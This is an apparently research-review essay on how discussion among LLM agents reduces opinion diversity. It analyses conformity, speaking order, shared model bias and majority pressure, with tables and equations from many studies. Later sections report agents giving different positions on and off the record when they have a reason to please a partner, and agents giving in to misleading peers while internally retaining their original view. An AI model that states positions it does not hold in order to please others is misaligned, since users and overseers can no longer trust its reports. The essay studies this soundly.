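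All 21 unanimous groups ended at an extreme, with every agent strongly for or every agent strongly against. If agents had averaged one another's positions, they would have ended near 0, because the starting opinions were balanced around neutral. Variance would be zero in either case, so Fadel and colleagues also measured how far agents stood from neutral. This distance averaged 0.70 in the first round. After ten rounds, it had risen to 0.78 for agents in groups and fallen to 0.60 for solo agents.

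Measurement error may exaggerate how extreme the groups became. One of the researchers labeled 1,473 texts by hand, and the scoring model's label matched for 62% and was within one step for 93%. When the labels differed, the model's was usually more extreme. However, the same model scored the solo runs, and a one-step error in strength would rarely move an agent to the other side. The agents also declared their own positions, which no other agent saw, and by these declarations groups again ended below their solo control in 98 of 108 runs.

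For a simulated public, this is worse than a compromise would be. A user who sees only the last round would find a population united behind a strong opinion, although the designer had split it evenly. A single run is a poor guide even to how such a discussion usually ends. In only 8 of the 36 combinations of model, topic and network did all three random seeds lead to the same kind of outcome, such as unanimity or a surviving minority. More than half of the agents also had the confirmation-bias instruction, and this did not prevent the convergence. (Three prompt-based remedies mostly delayed it by about a round.)

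### What the three networks can and cannot show

The fully connected groups lost the most variance and the small-world groups the least. The two networks differ in both their pattern of links and their density, the number of neighbors each agent has. An agent reads 24 texts per round in the fully connected network and about six in the small-world network, which is a ring with a few long-distance shortcuts. The larger loss could come from reading four times as many texts or from the absence of separate neighborhoods, and we can't determine which from these runs.

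A fair test of the pattern would hold the number of neighbors fixed. The two sparse networks, a ring and a pair of dense communities with few links between them, come close to this. The communities lost more variance than the ring (82% against 70%), which hints that density is not the only factor. But their agents also had slightly more neighbors, and the difference in variance loss was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Even the contrast between the fully connected and small-world networks became unclear when the researchers used the agents' declared positions.

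Groups lost diversity in all three networks that Fadel and colleagues tested. They assigned agents to communities without regard to the agents' views, so the experiment does not test whether clusters of like-minded agents would protect a minority view.

### Why the two losses differ so much

To compare 4% with 70–86%, we first need the same units. Xu and colleagues report a distance, while variance is a squared quantity, and squaring makes a proportional fall look larger. For $N$ agents on a scale from −1 to +1, this formula converts variance to a root-mean-square distance between two agents, on a 0–100 scale:

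$$D=100\sqrt{\frac{2N\sigma^2}{4(N-1)}}$$

On this scale, Fadel and colleagues' agents started about 55 points apart. They ended 41 points apart when they worked alone and 20 to 29 points apart in groups. The groups therefore lost 46% to 64% of the original distance, and their final distance was 29% to 52% smaller than that of the agents working alone.

The number of rounds accounts for much of the remaining difference between the two studies. After a single exposure, the groups' distances were only about 4% to 10% below those of the solo agents, close to the 4% that Xu and colleagues found after one round. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the studies agree fairly well on the effect of reading other agents' answers once.

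Repetition can turn a small effect into a large one. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, put two agents on opposite sides of a subjective choice and let them talk for ten rounds. The agents read each other's arguments but not each other's final decisions. The models were Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Suppose that in each round a disagreeing pair has a chance $b$ of coming to agree, and an agreeing pair has a chance $a$ of falling out again. The probability that the pair agrees after $t$ rounds is then

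$$p(t)=\frac{b}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^t\right]$$

With hypothetical values of $b=0.2$ and $a=0.05$, 20% of pairs agree after one round and 75% after ten, and the share levels off at 80%. The agents are no easier to persuade in the tenth round than in the first. Across models and topics, this formula's predictions differed from the observed agreement rate by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a constant rate. The experiment had no control in which agents worked alone, so $b$ includes changes that agents would have made anyway.

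Repetition alone doesn't explain why Xu and colleagues' systems lost little more over five rounds while Fadel and colleagues' groups kept converging. The experiments differ in at least five other ways:

- Fadel and colleagues' agents read their own previous text, so a shift in one round carried over to the next. Xu and colleagues' agents started again from their nationality each time.
- One set of agents read arguments and the other read only numbers.
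- The groups had 25 agents in one study and five in the other.
- Fadel and colleagues used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while Xu and colleagues included much larger ones.
- Fadel and colleagues' agents started about 55 points apart, against about 29, so they had more diversity to lose. After ten rounds of argument, they were still roughly as far apart as the national agents had been before reading anything, or somewhat closer.

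No experiment has varied these five differences one at a time. The most obvious candidate is the use of arguments, and *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that a peer's reasoning influenced agents more than its bare answer. But free text does not always increase convergence. Fadel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents allocating funds kept more diversity when they formed opinions freely than when they chose among options. This evidence is too weak to support even a guess at how the five differences rank.

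### When convergence is a gain

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used questions with correct answers to tell useful changes from harmful ones. Five agents on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The agents initially disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. For 1,040 of these, the researchers had every agent answer again in three separate conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with both the others' answers and their reasoning.

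When agents reconsidered their 5,200 individual answers alone, they changed 37% of them, leaving 3,277 stable answers. After seeing the others' choices, agents switched 29.3% of these stable answers to one that another agent had given. Hao and colleagues count only these switches as conformity in the strict sense. Overall, 47% of all answers changed after the agents saw their peers' choices, and a study without the solo condition might have attributed all of those changes to peer influence. Only 39% of them meet the stricter definition.

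The 37% comes from questions on which copies of the same model had already disagreed, so it is not a general rate of instability. On all 198 questions of another test, GPQA-Diamond, agents changed 9% of their answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. The rate also varies widely by model. On the MMLU-Pro questions where each model's agents disagreed, it ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers, 48%, after seeing its peers' choices, which seem to have had a steadying effect on that model.

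The 29.3% is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers classified an answer as stable after a single solo repetition. An agent whose answers vary at random could pass that check and then match a peer's answer by chance in the next condition, which would inflate the figure. Such an agent could also fail the check by chance and be left out of the count, even though its peers would have persuaded it.

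| Type of change | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without peers | 727 | 452 | 744 | 1,923 |
| Switched after seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 | 960 |
| Switched only after seeing their reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 | 487 |

The 960 switches produced a net gain of only 54 correct answers. Agents that kept their answers when shown only other agents' answers, but switched when shown the reasoning, did slightly worse, introducing more errors than they corrected. In both rows, about a third of the switches replaced one wrong answer with another, which brought the agents' answers closer together without making them more accurate.

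Whether convergence helps depends first on whether anyone in the group has the right answer. Among stable agents that started out wrong, 49% had no peer with the correct answer, and only 11% faced a majority that had it. When at least one peer was correct, wrong agents adopted the correct answer more often (33%) than correct agents adopted a wrong one (24%), after adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's original answer.

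The number of correct peers also made a large difference. In a further test, Hao and colleagues took agents that had started out wrong and controlled how many of their four peers gave the correct answer. The agents then answered correctly 6% of the time with no correct peer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. A single correct peer therefore rarely persuaded an agent, and when three were correct, a simple majority vote would already have given the right answer.

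This helps to explain why reading one another's reasoning improved the group's accuracy no more than reconsidering alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority answer was correct 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% of the time after the agents had either read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

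Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, found larger gains with weaker models. They ran 6,525 debates among three copies of the same small open model, such as Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B. Debate turned 251 correct majorities wrong and 804 wrong majorities right, which raised accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. These debates were not compared with agents revising alone. A follow-up made that comparison and found that agents revising alone scored 1.4 to 4.8 points below debating agents when ties counted as wrong. When ties received partial credit, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favor of debate to 0.4 points against it. Much of the benefit of peers in these settings therefore came from breaking ties.

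How often agents change their answers is a poor indicator of whether the changes help. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but debate overturned 2.2% of Claude's correct majorities and 8.5% of Llama's.

A minority with the right answer can also help only if it speaks up. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* gives a threshold for this. In the model presented by that 2026 paper, discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent less often than

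$$c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

where $\gamma$ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves and $a$ is the rate at which they come to accept an answer that they have stated. If $\gamma$ were 0.1 and $a$ were 0.3, discussion could help only when agents hid their disagreement less than a quarter of the time.

Even when debate improves accuracy, agreement afterwards is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. Batra and colleagues compared debate with a solo control on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, using three agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. On questions with a reference answer, debate beat a vote among independent agents by about one percentage point for two of the models, and by less for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than in the solo control. In longer debates,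 the three agents' errors became so similar that together the agents provided little more information than one independent agent.

On questions of value, the closest equivalent to correcting an error is moving towards the views of the people the agent represents. By that standard, the slight rise in alignment in Xu and colleagues' test is a small gain to weigh against the lost diversity. Fadel and colleagues' agents did not represent any surveyed group, so their convergence has no such benefit.

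### Other measures and newer models

The size of the loss also depends on how diversity is measured. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven chat models 100 open-ended questions and sorted the opinions in their answers into categories. Compared with no persona, detailed personas increased the number of categories by 46% when each agent answered once alone and by 82% when it answered three times alone. When five agents held a three-round discussion, the increase was only 15%. But personas raised the average distance between opinions by 12% to 14% in all three settings. Distance alone would therefore suggest that discussion barely reduces the effect of personas.

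*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* followed about 1,200 survey respondents, simulated with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, through an average of six conversations each. Between 2% and 6% of them drifted from their initial values, but the researchers measured those values from each agent's first two conversations, which averaged almost ten turns apiece. The low drift rate therefore shows that agents were fairly stable after two conversations. An agent that gave way to its partner before then would be counted among the 55% to 68% that failed to express their assigned values in the first place. A private questionnaire before the first conversation would show how much agents changed during those first two.

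These results don't cover the frontier models of late 2026. Hao and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4o, and the discussion experiments that tested value questions with a solo control used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The newest large model named in the social exposure results is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. No published test seems to measure value diversity before and after interaction, with a solo control, in any newer model.

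Li and colleagues offer one hint about what extra reasoning does. When they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, debate overturned fewer correct majorities (33 instead of 43 in 2,000 debates) and also corrected fewer wrong ones (49 instead of 78). The second number fell partly because fewer majorities were wrong to begin with. Fadel and colleagues warn against assuming that larger models will stay more independent, since earlier work found that more accurate models are more likely to share the same errors.

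## Do agents follow the majority, the first speaker or their shared bias?

Agents follow all three, to a degree that depends on the backbone model and on whether they answer at the same time or in turn. Arguments also influence them. All of these influences make answers more alike, so a fall in diversity doesn't show which one caused it. But they should lead a group to different final positions.

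| Force | Prediction | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of peers | The answer with the most supporters gains, whatever it is | Change how many agents hold each answer |
| Speaking order | The first answer gains, whoever gives it | Reverse the order and keep the agents |
| Leaning shared through the backbone | Agents on every side move towards the same answer | Change the backbone, or let agents answer again alone |
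| Persuasive argument | The better-argued answer gains, even with few supporters | Change the arguments and keep the numbers |

What agents follow affects how much their output varies. A different group or speaking order can change the result if agents follow the majority or the first speaker, but if they follow a shared bias, every run tends to reach the same result.

### Lone dissenters and their allies

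In an early attempt to measure these forces, Baltaji and colleagues (2024) compared the private answers of GPT-3.5-Turbo agents before and after a discussion. They sorted the agents by how their group had split at the start. After a debate, 45.95% of lone dissenters had changed their private answer, and 88.24% of those had adopted the answer their group reported. About 41% of all lone dissenters therefore switched to the group's answer.

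| Starting split | Agent's position | Changed private answer | Share of changes that matched the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Unanimous | 14.53% | 59.78% |
| 4–1 | Majority of four | 31.26% | 67.87% |
| 4–1 | Lone dissenter | 45.95% | 88.24% |
| 3–2 | Majority of three | 31.30% | 69.23% |
| 3–2 | Minority of two | 43.54% | 79.12% |
| 3–1–1 | One of two separate dissenters | 54.55% | 76.19% |
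| 1–1–1–1–1 | Everyone differs | 74.39% | 69.67% |

These figures overstate how far agents follow a majority. Agents in a majority of four also changed their answers 31% of the time, so being the lone dissenter added only about 15 percentage points. Even that difference may not be due to peer influence, because an answer that only one of five copies of the same model gave is more likely to be a chance result that would change on a second attempt. The experiment had no solo control like the one Hao and colleagues used to separate such changes from conformity. The 88% also partly reflects the use of two-option questions, such as whether to admit Ukraine, on which a dissenter who changes can only move to the majority's answer.

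Baltaji and colleagues compared their results with the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s. Asch put one person in a group where everyone else gave the same wrong answer to an easy question, such as which of several lines matched another in length. People often went along with the group, but did so much less often when they had a single ally. An ally seemed to make almost no difference among the GPT-3.5 agents. In a minority of two, 43.54% of agents changed, compared with 45.95% of lone dissenters.

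A fairer comparison keeps the majority at three. Dissenters changed their answer 54.55% of the time when the other dissenter held a third view and 43.54% when the two agreed, so an ally may have reduced changes by about 11 percentage points. The gap was 14 points when agents were told to collaborate instead of debate. This comparison isn't clean either, because a three-way split requires at least three options, and more options may mean more random changes. An ally probably helped these agents, but far less than it helped Asch's participants.

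The agents also changed most when all five disagreed and there was no majority to follow. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that any opinion voiced in the discussion influences the agents roughly in proportion to how often it appears, because a language model receives the other participants' contributions as more text in the prompt. This would explain why an ally had little effect and why agents in the most divided groups changed so often.

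Newer and larger models may be better at resisting a majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested models against a unanimous wrong majority and reports a rank correlation of −0.78 between model size and conformity when the models reasoned before answering. When they gave only an answer, the correlation was −0.47 and not statistically significant. Larger models were also more accurate on the same questions, so they may have conformed less because they more often knew the answer. Models conformed more on harder tasks. It is unclear how these results apply to questions of value, where a more capable model has no correct answer to rely on.

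### The advantage of speaking first

In Baltaji and colleagues' discussions, the agent that spoke first had a disproportionate influence on the group's answer, regardless of how the group was initially split. This influence was weaker in more divided groups and when the instructions called for debate. But the chat manager chose who spoke, so the first speakers were not a random sample of the agents.

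Openers also frequently abandoned their own private answer in their first message, before anyone else had written. They tended to switch to the most common answer among the group's private responses, which they had not seen. Baltaji and colleagues attribute this to perceived peer pressure, since the agents knew one another's nationalities. I would add a simpler possibility, that openers fell back on the answer GPT-3.5 favors. This would look the same as anticipating the majority, because that answer is often also the most common one among five copies of GPT-3.5.

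In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) isolated the effect of speaking order by reversing it and keeping everything else fixed. Each debate had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, in ten combinations such as GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds on multiple-choice questions with correct answers. When the two sides had answered differently alone and the group adopted one of their answers, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.84% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.83% if it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.78% and 66.43% respectively.

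The 21-point effect of changing the speaking order includes more than the advantage of speaking first. A stronger model that speaks last reads two opposing answers before it writes anything, so it faces a majority as well as a disadvantage of position. It still prevailed more than half the time, contrary to what we would expect if agents simply followed the majority.

*Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) found a similar pattern in two-sided debates between agents. The agent that spoke first won more often than chance, whichever side it argued.

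### Inertia and conformity in moral debates

Whether speaking order matters depends on when agents commit to an answer. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compares debates in which agents answer simultaneously with debates in which they take turns. It uses the 1,000 everyday dilemmas that most divided commenters in a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without personas, had to blame the person who posted, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. A debate ended when the agents agreed or after four rounds.

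In the simultaneous debates, which paired two models at a time, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas, depending on its partner. The other two models revised theirs in 28% to 41% of dilemmas.

Mixing backbones produced disagreement at the start, but the final verdicts mostly reflected GPT-4.1's, largely because a pair has no majority and GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas and later agreed on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six debates, so at least 284 of those agreements (98%) were on its original verdict. By the same calculation, so were at least 214 of its 245 agreements with Claude (87%). GPT-4.1 had cleared the person who posted in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51% to 56% for its partners, and the final verdicts also leaned towards clearing the poster.

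To separate the forces, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a multinomial model, a statistical model that estimates the probability of each possible verdict. It gives every verdict $v$ a score for language model $m$, dilemma $d$ and round $r$:

$$s(v)=\theta_{mv}+\phi_{dv}+\alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[v=v_{m,r-1}]+\gamma^{\text{prev}}_m\,n^{\text{prev}}_v+\gamma^{\text{within}}_m\,n^{\text{within}}_v$$

The score $s(v)$ of a verdict is the sum of five terms: the language model's general preference for the verdict, how well the verdict suits the dilemma, a bonus if the model gave it in the previous round, a bonus for each time other agents gave it in earlier rounds, and a bonus for each time they gave it earlier in the same round. The bonus $\alpha_m$ for repeating a verdict is inertia, and the two $\gamma$ terms are conformity. The probability of a verdict is $e^{s(v)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s(v)}$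 over all five verdicts. The table shows how much each bonus multiplies a verdict's odds.

| Language model | Gave it in the previous round | Another agent gave it in an earlier round | Another agent gave it earlier in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Under these estimates, one agent could hold out against two. Suppose that GPT-4.1 blames one party, Claude and Gemini blame the other, and all three answer again simultaneously. If they choose only between those two verdicts and have no other preference, GPT-4.1's odds of keeping its verdict are 8.31 divided by 1.30 twice, once for each opposing peer. That gives 4.9 to 1, or a probability of 83%. Claude and Gemini each have one peer who agrees and one who disagrees, so the peer effects cancel, and they keep their verdicts with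 probabilities of 81% and 73%. The majority is therefore more likely to lose at least one member (40%) than the lone dissenter is to switch (17%).

The estimates also show why the same language model can look stubborn in one debate and compliant in another. GPT-4.1 had the strongest inertia, but inertia only makes an agent keep an answer it has already given. GPT-4.1 also had the strongest conformity within a round. If it would otherwise have favored one verdict by nine to one, reading a different verdict from an earlier speaker would reduce those odds to about even.

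The debates in which agents took turns support this. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time. With the order reversed, they did so only 40% of the time, below the 66% when neither could see the other's verdict. Reading GPT-4.1's verdict may have pushed Claude away from it, although the instructions also differed slightly. When all three models debated, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of dilemmas towards clearing the person who posted if it spoke first and Claude last, but not if Claude spoke second.

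The model's estimates of weak inertia may partly reflect instability in agents' verdicts. Gemini's first verdict in a simultaneous debate matched the verdict it gave without a debate in only about 54% of dilemmas, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.1 and 71% to 78% for Claude. A difference in the solo prompt accounts for part of the mismatch. No agent answered a second round without seeing its partner's answer, so we don't know how many of Gemini's revisions its partners caused.

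Instructions changed how often the models revised, but not their ranking. When the prompt gave agreement the same weight as correctness, GPT-4.1 revised more often but was still the least flexible of the three, and the share of its debates with Gemini that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3%. When agents were instead told to convince their opponent, that share rose to 23.9%.

### Do agents persuade one another?

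If agents were persuaded by each other's arguments, those that came to agree on a verdict should also come to agree on the reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured similarity as the number of values two explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either. Similarity rose by roughly 30% to 60% in debates that went from disagreement to consensus, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus.

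Agents that reached consensus therefore lost variety in their reasons as well as their verdicts. But this is weak evidence of persuasion, because an agent that switches its verdict for any reason must then justify the new one, and explanations of the same verdict tend to cite the same values. Similarity at the end of these debates was between 0.42 and 0.45, about the same as the average for all rounds in which the agents agreed, so the change in verdict may have caused the rise in similarity.

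Experiments that directly vary the arguments give better evidence. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read the answers and reasoning of five peers before answering questions that each had a correct answer. They told some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. The models included Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

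Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed once three of the five peers were wrong. With all five wrong, Gemma 3 12B scored below 10%. This sharp drop looks much more like following a majority than the gradual pattern among the GPT-3.5 agents does. However, each additional wrong peer also added an argument, so the number of supporters and the amount of persuasive text rose together.

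The arguments themselves also affected accuracy. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, accuracy fell on most tasks. On a test of social bias, the drop was 3 to 4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B. It was about 10 points for Qwen2.5-14B on questions whose text contained enough information to answer them. Misleading peers also lowered accuracy more when they ran on a more capable model. Appeals to expertise, logic or emotion had no additional effect on the 7B model but sometimes lowered the 14B model's accuracy, by up to 7 points.

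A longer or more skillful argument can win an agent over without more supporters. Length persuaded agents even when the answer was wrong, so this isn't necessarily a good sign for a debate about values. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that an agent may also give way in its answer while its internal state still represents its original premise.

### The pull of the backbone

Peers and the backbone's own leaning can both bring two agents together, but they affect the pair's average opinion differently. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, used this kind of difference to estimate the two effects separately. In its simplest form, their equation for how agent $i$ changes its opinion $x_i$ after hearing agent $j$ is

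$$\Delta x_i=a\,(x_j-x_i)+b\,(s-x_i)$$

where $s$ is the model's default stance on the topic, $a$ is the strength of peer influence and $b$ is the pull of the default. Both effects fade over the rounds. The full version adds terms for a tendency to agree with any statement and for a pull towards the first speaker's opening position.

Suppose two agents start at −2 and 0 on a scale from −2 to +2, and the default stance is +1. With $a=0.3$ and no pull from the default, they move to −1.4 and −0.6, and their average stays at −1. With $b=0.3$ and no peer influence, they move to −1.1 and +0.3. Their opinions are closer together in both cases, but only the pull toward the default changes the average, which rises to −0.4.

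Brockers and colleagues ran five-round conversations on 12 topics, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. In all six models, which included Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the default stance on its own explained more of the opinion changes than any other single factor. Peer influence came second for most models. For GPT-4o mini and Grok, it was about as strong as the default stance or stronger, but the agents' opinions changed little, and those of Grok's agents did not converge.

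The researchers also changed the models' leaning by training five versions of Mixtral, an older open model, on Telegram messages that expressed different opinions about climate change. The positions these agents moved towards varied with the opinions in their training data. A persona in the prompt leaves the underlying model's default leaning in place, which helps explain why agents with opposite instructions drift to the same side.

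The pull towards the first speaker explained very little, and in five of the six models it was slightly negative. This conflicts with order effects found elsewhere. One likely reason is that both agents received an opinion before either spoke, much as agents in a simultaneous debate commit to a verdict first. That cannot be the full explanation, because the opening agents in *Beyond Inefficiency* had an advantage even though both sides had a position to argue.

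### How a small bias becomes a consensus

Bias and conformity can also reinforce each other. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with an equation from the physics of magnets, in which many small parts tend to align with their neighbors. Each agent chooses between two answers, coded +1 and −1, and $m$ is the average choice. An even split gives $m=0$, and unanimity gives +1 or −1. For a large group and a question with no correct answer, the average in the next round is

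$$m(t+1)=\tanh\left(\frac{J\,m(t)+h}{T}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the strength of conformity, which grows with the number of peers an agent reads, and $h$ is each agent's own bias towards +1. $T$ is noise, which Okawa controls through the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses words. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. When $J/T$ is greater than 1, even a slight bias can lead the whole group to one answer.

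If 60% of agents initially choose the favored answer, then $m=0.2$. With a bias of 0.1, conformity of 1 and noise of 0.5, the next average is tanh(0.6), or 0.54, so 77% now choose that answer. Repeating the calculation gives the first column of results below.

| Round | Conformity 1, noise 0.5 | Conformity 1, noise 2 | No conformity, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 77% | 57% | 60% |
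| 3 | 93% | 56% | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% | 60% |

Bias alone would keep the group at 60% for the favored answer. Conformity turns this into near unanimity, but only when noise is low. Even then, if 70% of agents start with the disfavored answer, more than 96% end up choosing it. Because of the bias, the disfavored answer needs an initial majority of just over 60% to win, instead of 50%. This may help explain why Fadel and colleagues' evenly divided groups often ended up on one side.

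Okawa tested the theory on choices between two meaningless symbols and on whether to assign a task to Jane or John. He set the bias by directly changing the probability of one answer. With GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.1 405B, low temperatures turned weak biases into near-unanimous final answers, and higher temperatures prevented this. However, low noise also makes isolated agents agree. With a bias of 0.1 and noise of 0.05, the equation predicts that 98% of agents will choose the favored answer without seeing any other agent's answer. So a unanimous final round is weak evidence of conformity unless the first round was more divided.

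Changes over the rounds are more informative. In a separate test, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended investments, and at low temperatures a modest preference for American assets grew into a consensus within one or two rounds. Okawa fitted the equation to the changes between rounds in the Jane and John task. DeepSeek V3 showed the strongest conformity, while the GPT-4.1 models had negative conformity values, meaning they tended to move away from the majority. Under the equation, agreement among those models comes from bias and low noise, not conformity. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek reached a weaker consensus than groups using only one of them, as expected if the models' biases differ.

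The two-choice setup leaves out much of what happens in a debate about values. Agents in the symbol and name tasks exchanged only their choices, not arguments, and could not compromise, express a weak preference or propose a third answer. Okawa's appendix extends the equation to more options but treats any two different answers as equally far apart, so admitting Ukraine after reforms would be no closer to admitting it now than to rejecting it.

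With more than two options, agents can also keep changing their answers without agreeing. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest revision rate in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, at 45%, but its debates ended without agreement 28% to 31% of the time. With five possible verdicts, an agent that switches may choose one that nobody else holds, whereas with only two, a disagreement ends as soon as one agent switches and the other does not.

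## When agents agree, have they changed their view or only their statement?

Agents that come to agree may have changed their views or only their statements, and experiments have found that either can change without the other. Social psychologists call a change of statement *public compliance* and a change of view *private acceptance*. If agents merely comply, their views still differ, but a count of their statements shows agreement.

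Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes a 1953 experiment that distinguished changes in students' views from changes in what they stated. Seventh-grade students received a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays giving their own views. Kelman urged some students to support the message and promised them a reward, and left others much freer to choose. The first group's essays supported the message most, but opinions, as measured by questionnaires, changed most in the freer group. In a later experiment, students who had heard a speaker with power over rewards expressed the new opinion only when that speaker could observe their answers.

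One test for compliance is to remove the audience and ask again. A language model agent's audience exists only as text in the prompt, so researchers remove it by telling the agent that nobody else will see its reply. The private reply is still an output, written in response to a prompt that describes a different situation, so it is not direct evidence of a belief.

### Public and private answers

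The rules of a ballot can change how an agent votes. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told agents that they preferred one fruit as a room decoration and that their peers preferred another. With four opposing peers, four of the six models conformed more often in a named ballot than in an anonymous one. Names hardly affected how often GPT-5.1 conformed, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. The difference between the two ballots measures *normative* influence, which in people comes from wanting acceptance. *Informational* influence, which comes from treating other people's answers as evidence, would operate in both ballots.

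*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026) examines weightier decisions: whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Two agents with different roles talked for five rounds. On each turn, an agent gave one position off the record and one in public, and only the public text entered the conversation. The two positions of the agent under study differed in 2.8% of turns at baseline and in 39.9% when its background gave it a reason to please its partner, such as a debt to a sponsor. When the background instead reinforced the agent's own role, they differed in only 0.5% of turns, so extra text in the prompt does not explain the increase. Models varied widely, from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

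Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the off-the-record replies as beliefs. A promise of confidentiality may simply lead a model to write the frank aside that a person in that role would make. The result still matters for diversity because the same agents produced two positions under one prompt but only one under the other.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) tested larger groups on social and political norms. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 of 20 agents were given an opinion opposing a policy, such as a neighborhood ban on gas leaf blowers, and the other four were given an opinion supporting it. The share of opposing agents that did not oppose the policy in public ranged from 64% (GPT-4o mini) to 94% (Kimi-K2.7) across eight models. The prompts told the agents to fit in and described the policy as popular. When the prompts did neither, the range was still 52% to 92%.

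It is hard to tell how much of this was compliance. YS collected private opinions only before the discussion, so an agent that changed its view during it also counts as conforming. Neutral statements count as conforming too, and some assigned opinions were so mild that an agent could express them faithfully and sound neutral. Opponents of the leaf-blower rule, for example, called its goal understandable but its timeline too fast. Human raters found about 12 percentage points more conformity than the keyword scoring did, so the scoring method probably did not inflate the totals.

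### Reading a premise that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent* (October 2026), Ni and Zou looked for an agent's original view in the model's internal activity instead of asking for another reply. Their questions take two steps to answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain, then from Spain to Madrid. Spain is the intermediate fact, or premise, and nobody in the conversation mentions it.

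The agent first answers alone, and the test continues only if its answer is correct. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which would be right for a building in Italy. The agent answers again, and the researchers check whether its internal activity still represents Spain at the point where the new answer begins.

A language model processes text in successive layers, each producing a long list of numbers. The readout, called the Jacobian lens, translates those numbers into a ranking of every word or word fragment the model can produce, based on their average effect on the model's output. Spain counts as present if it ranks in the top 100 out of at least 128,000. The score is how often the original premise is present minus how often an unrelated control, such as another country, is present, averaged over a set of layers. A score of 0 means the premise appears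 no more often than the control, and 1 means the premise always appears and the control never does.

An earlier test had tried to read the answer itself and failed. In that test, a coordinator told agents which multiple-choice letter to report, whatever their own answer was. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so it missed a difference between the agents' own answers and their reported ones that the researchers knew was there.

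The scores below cover only the agents that gave in to the three peers.

| Model | Gave in | Premise score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Premise score, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

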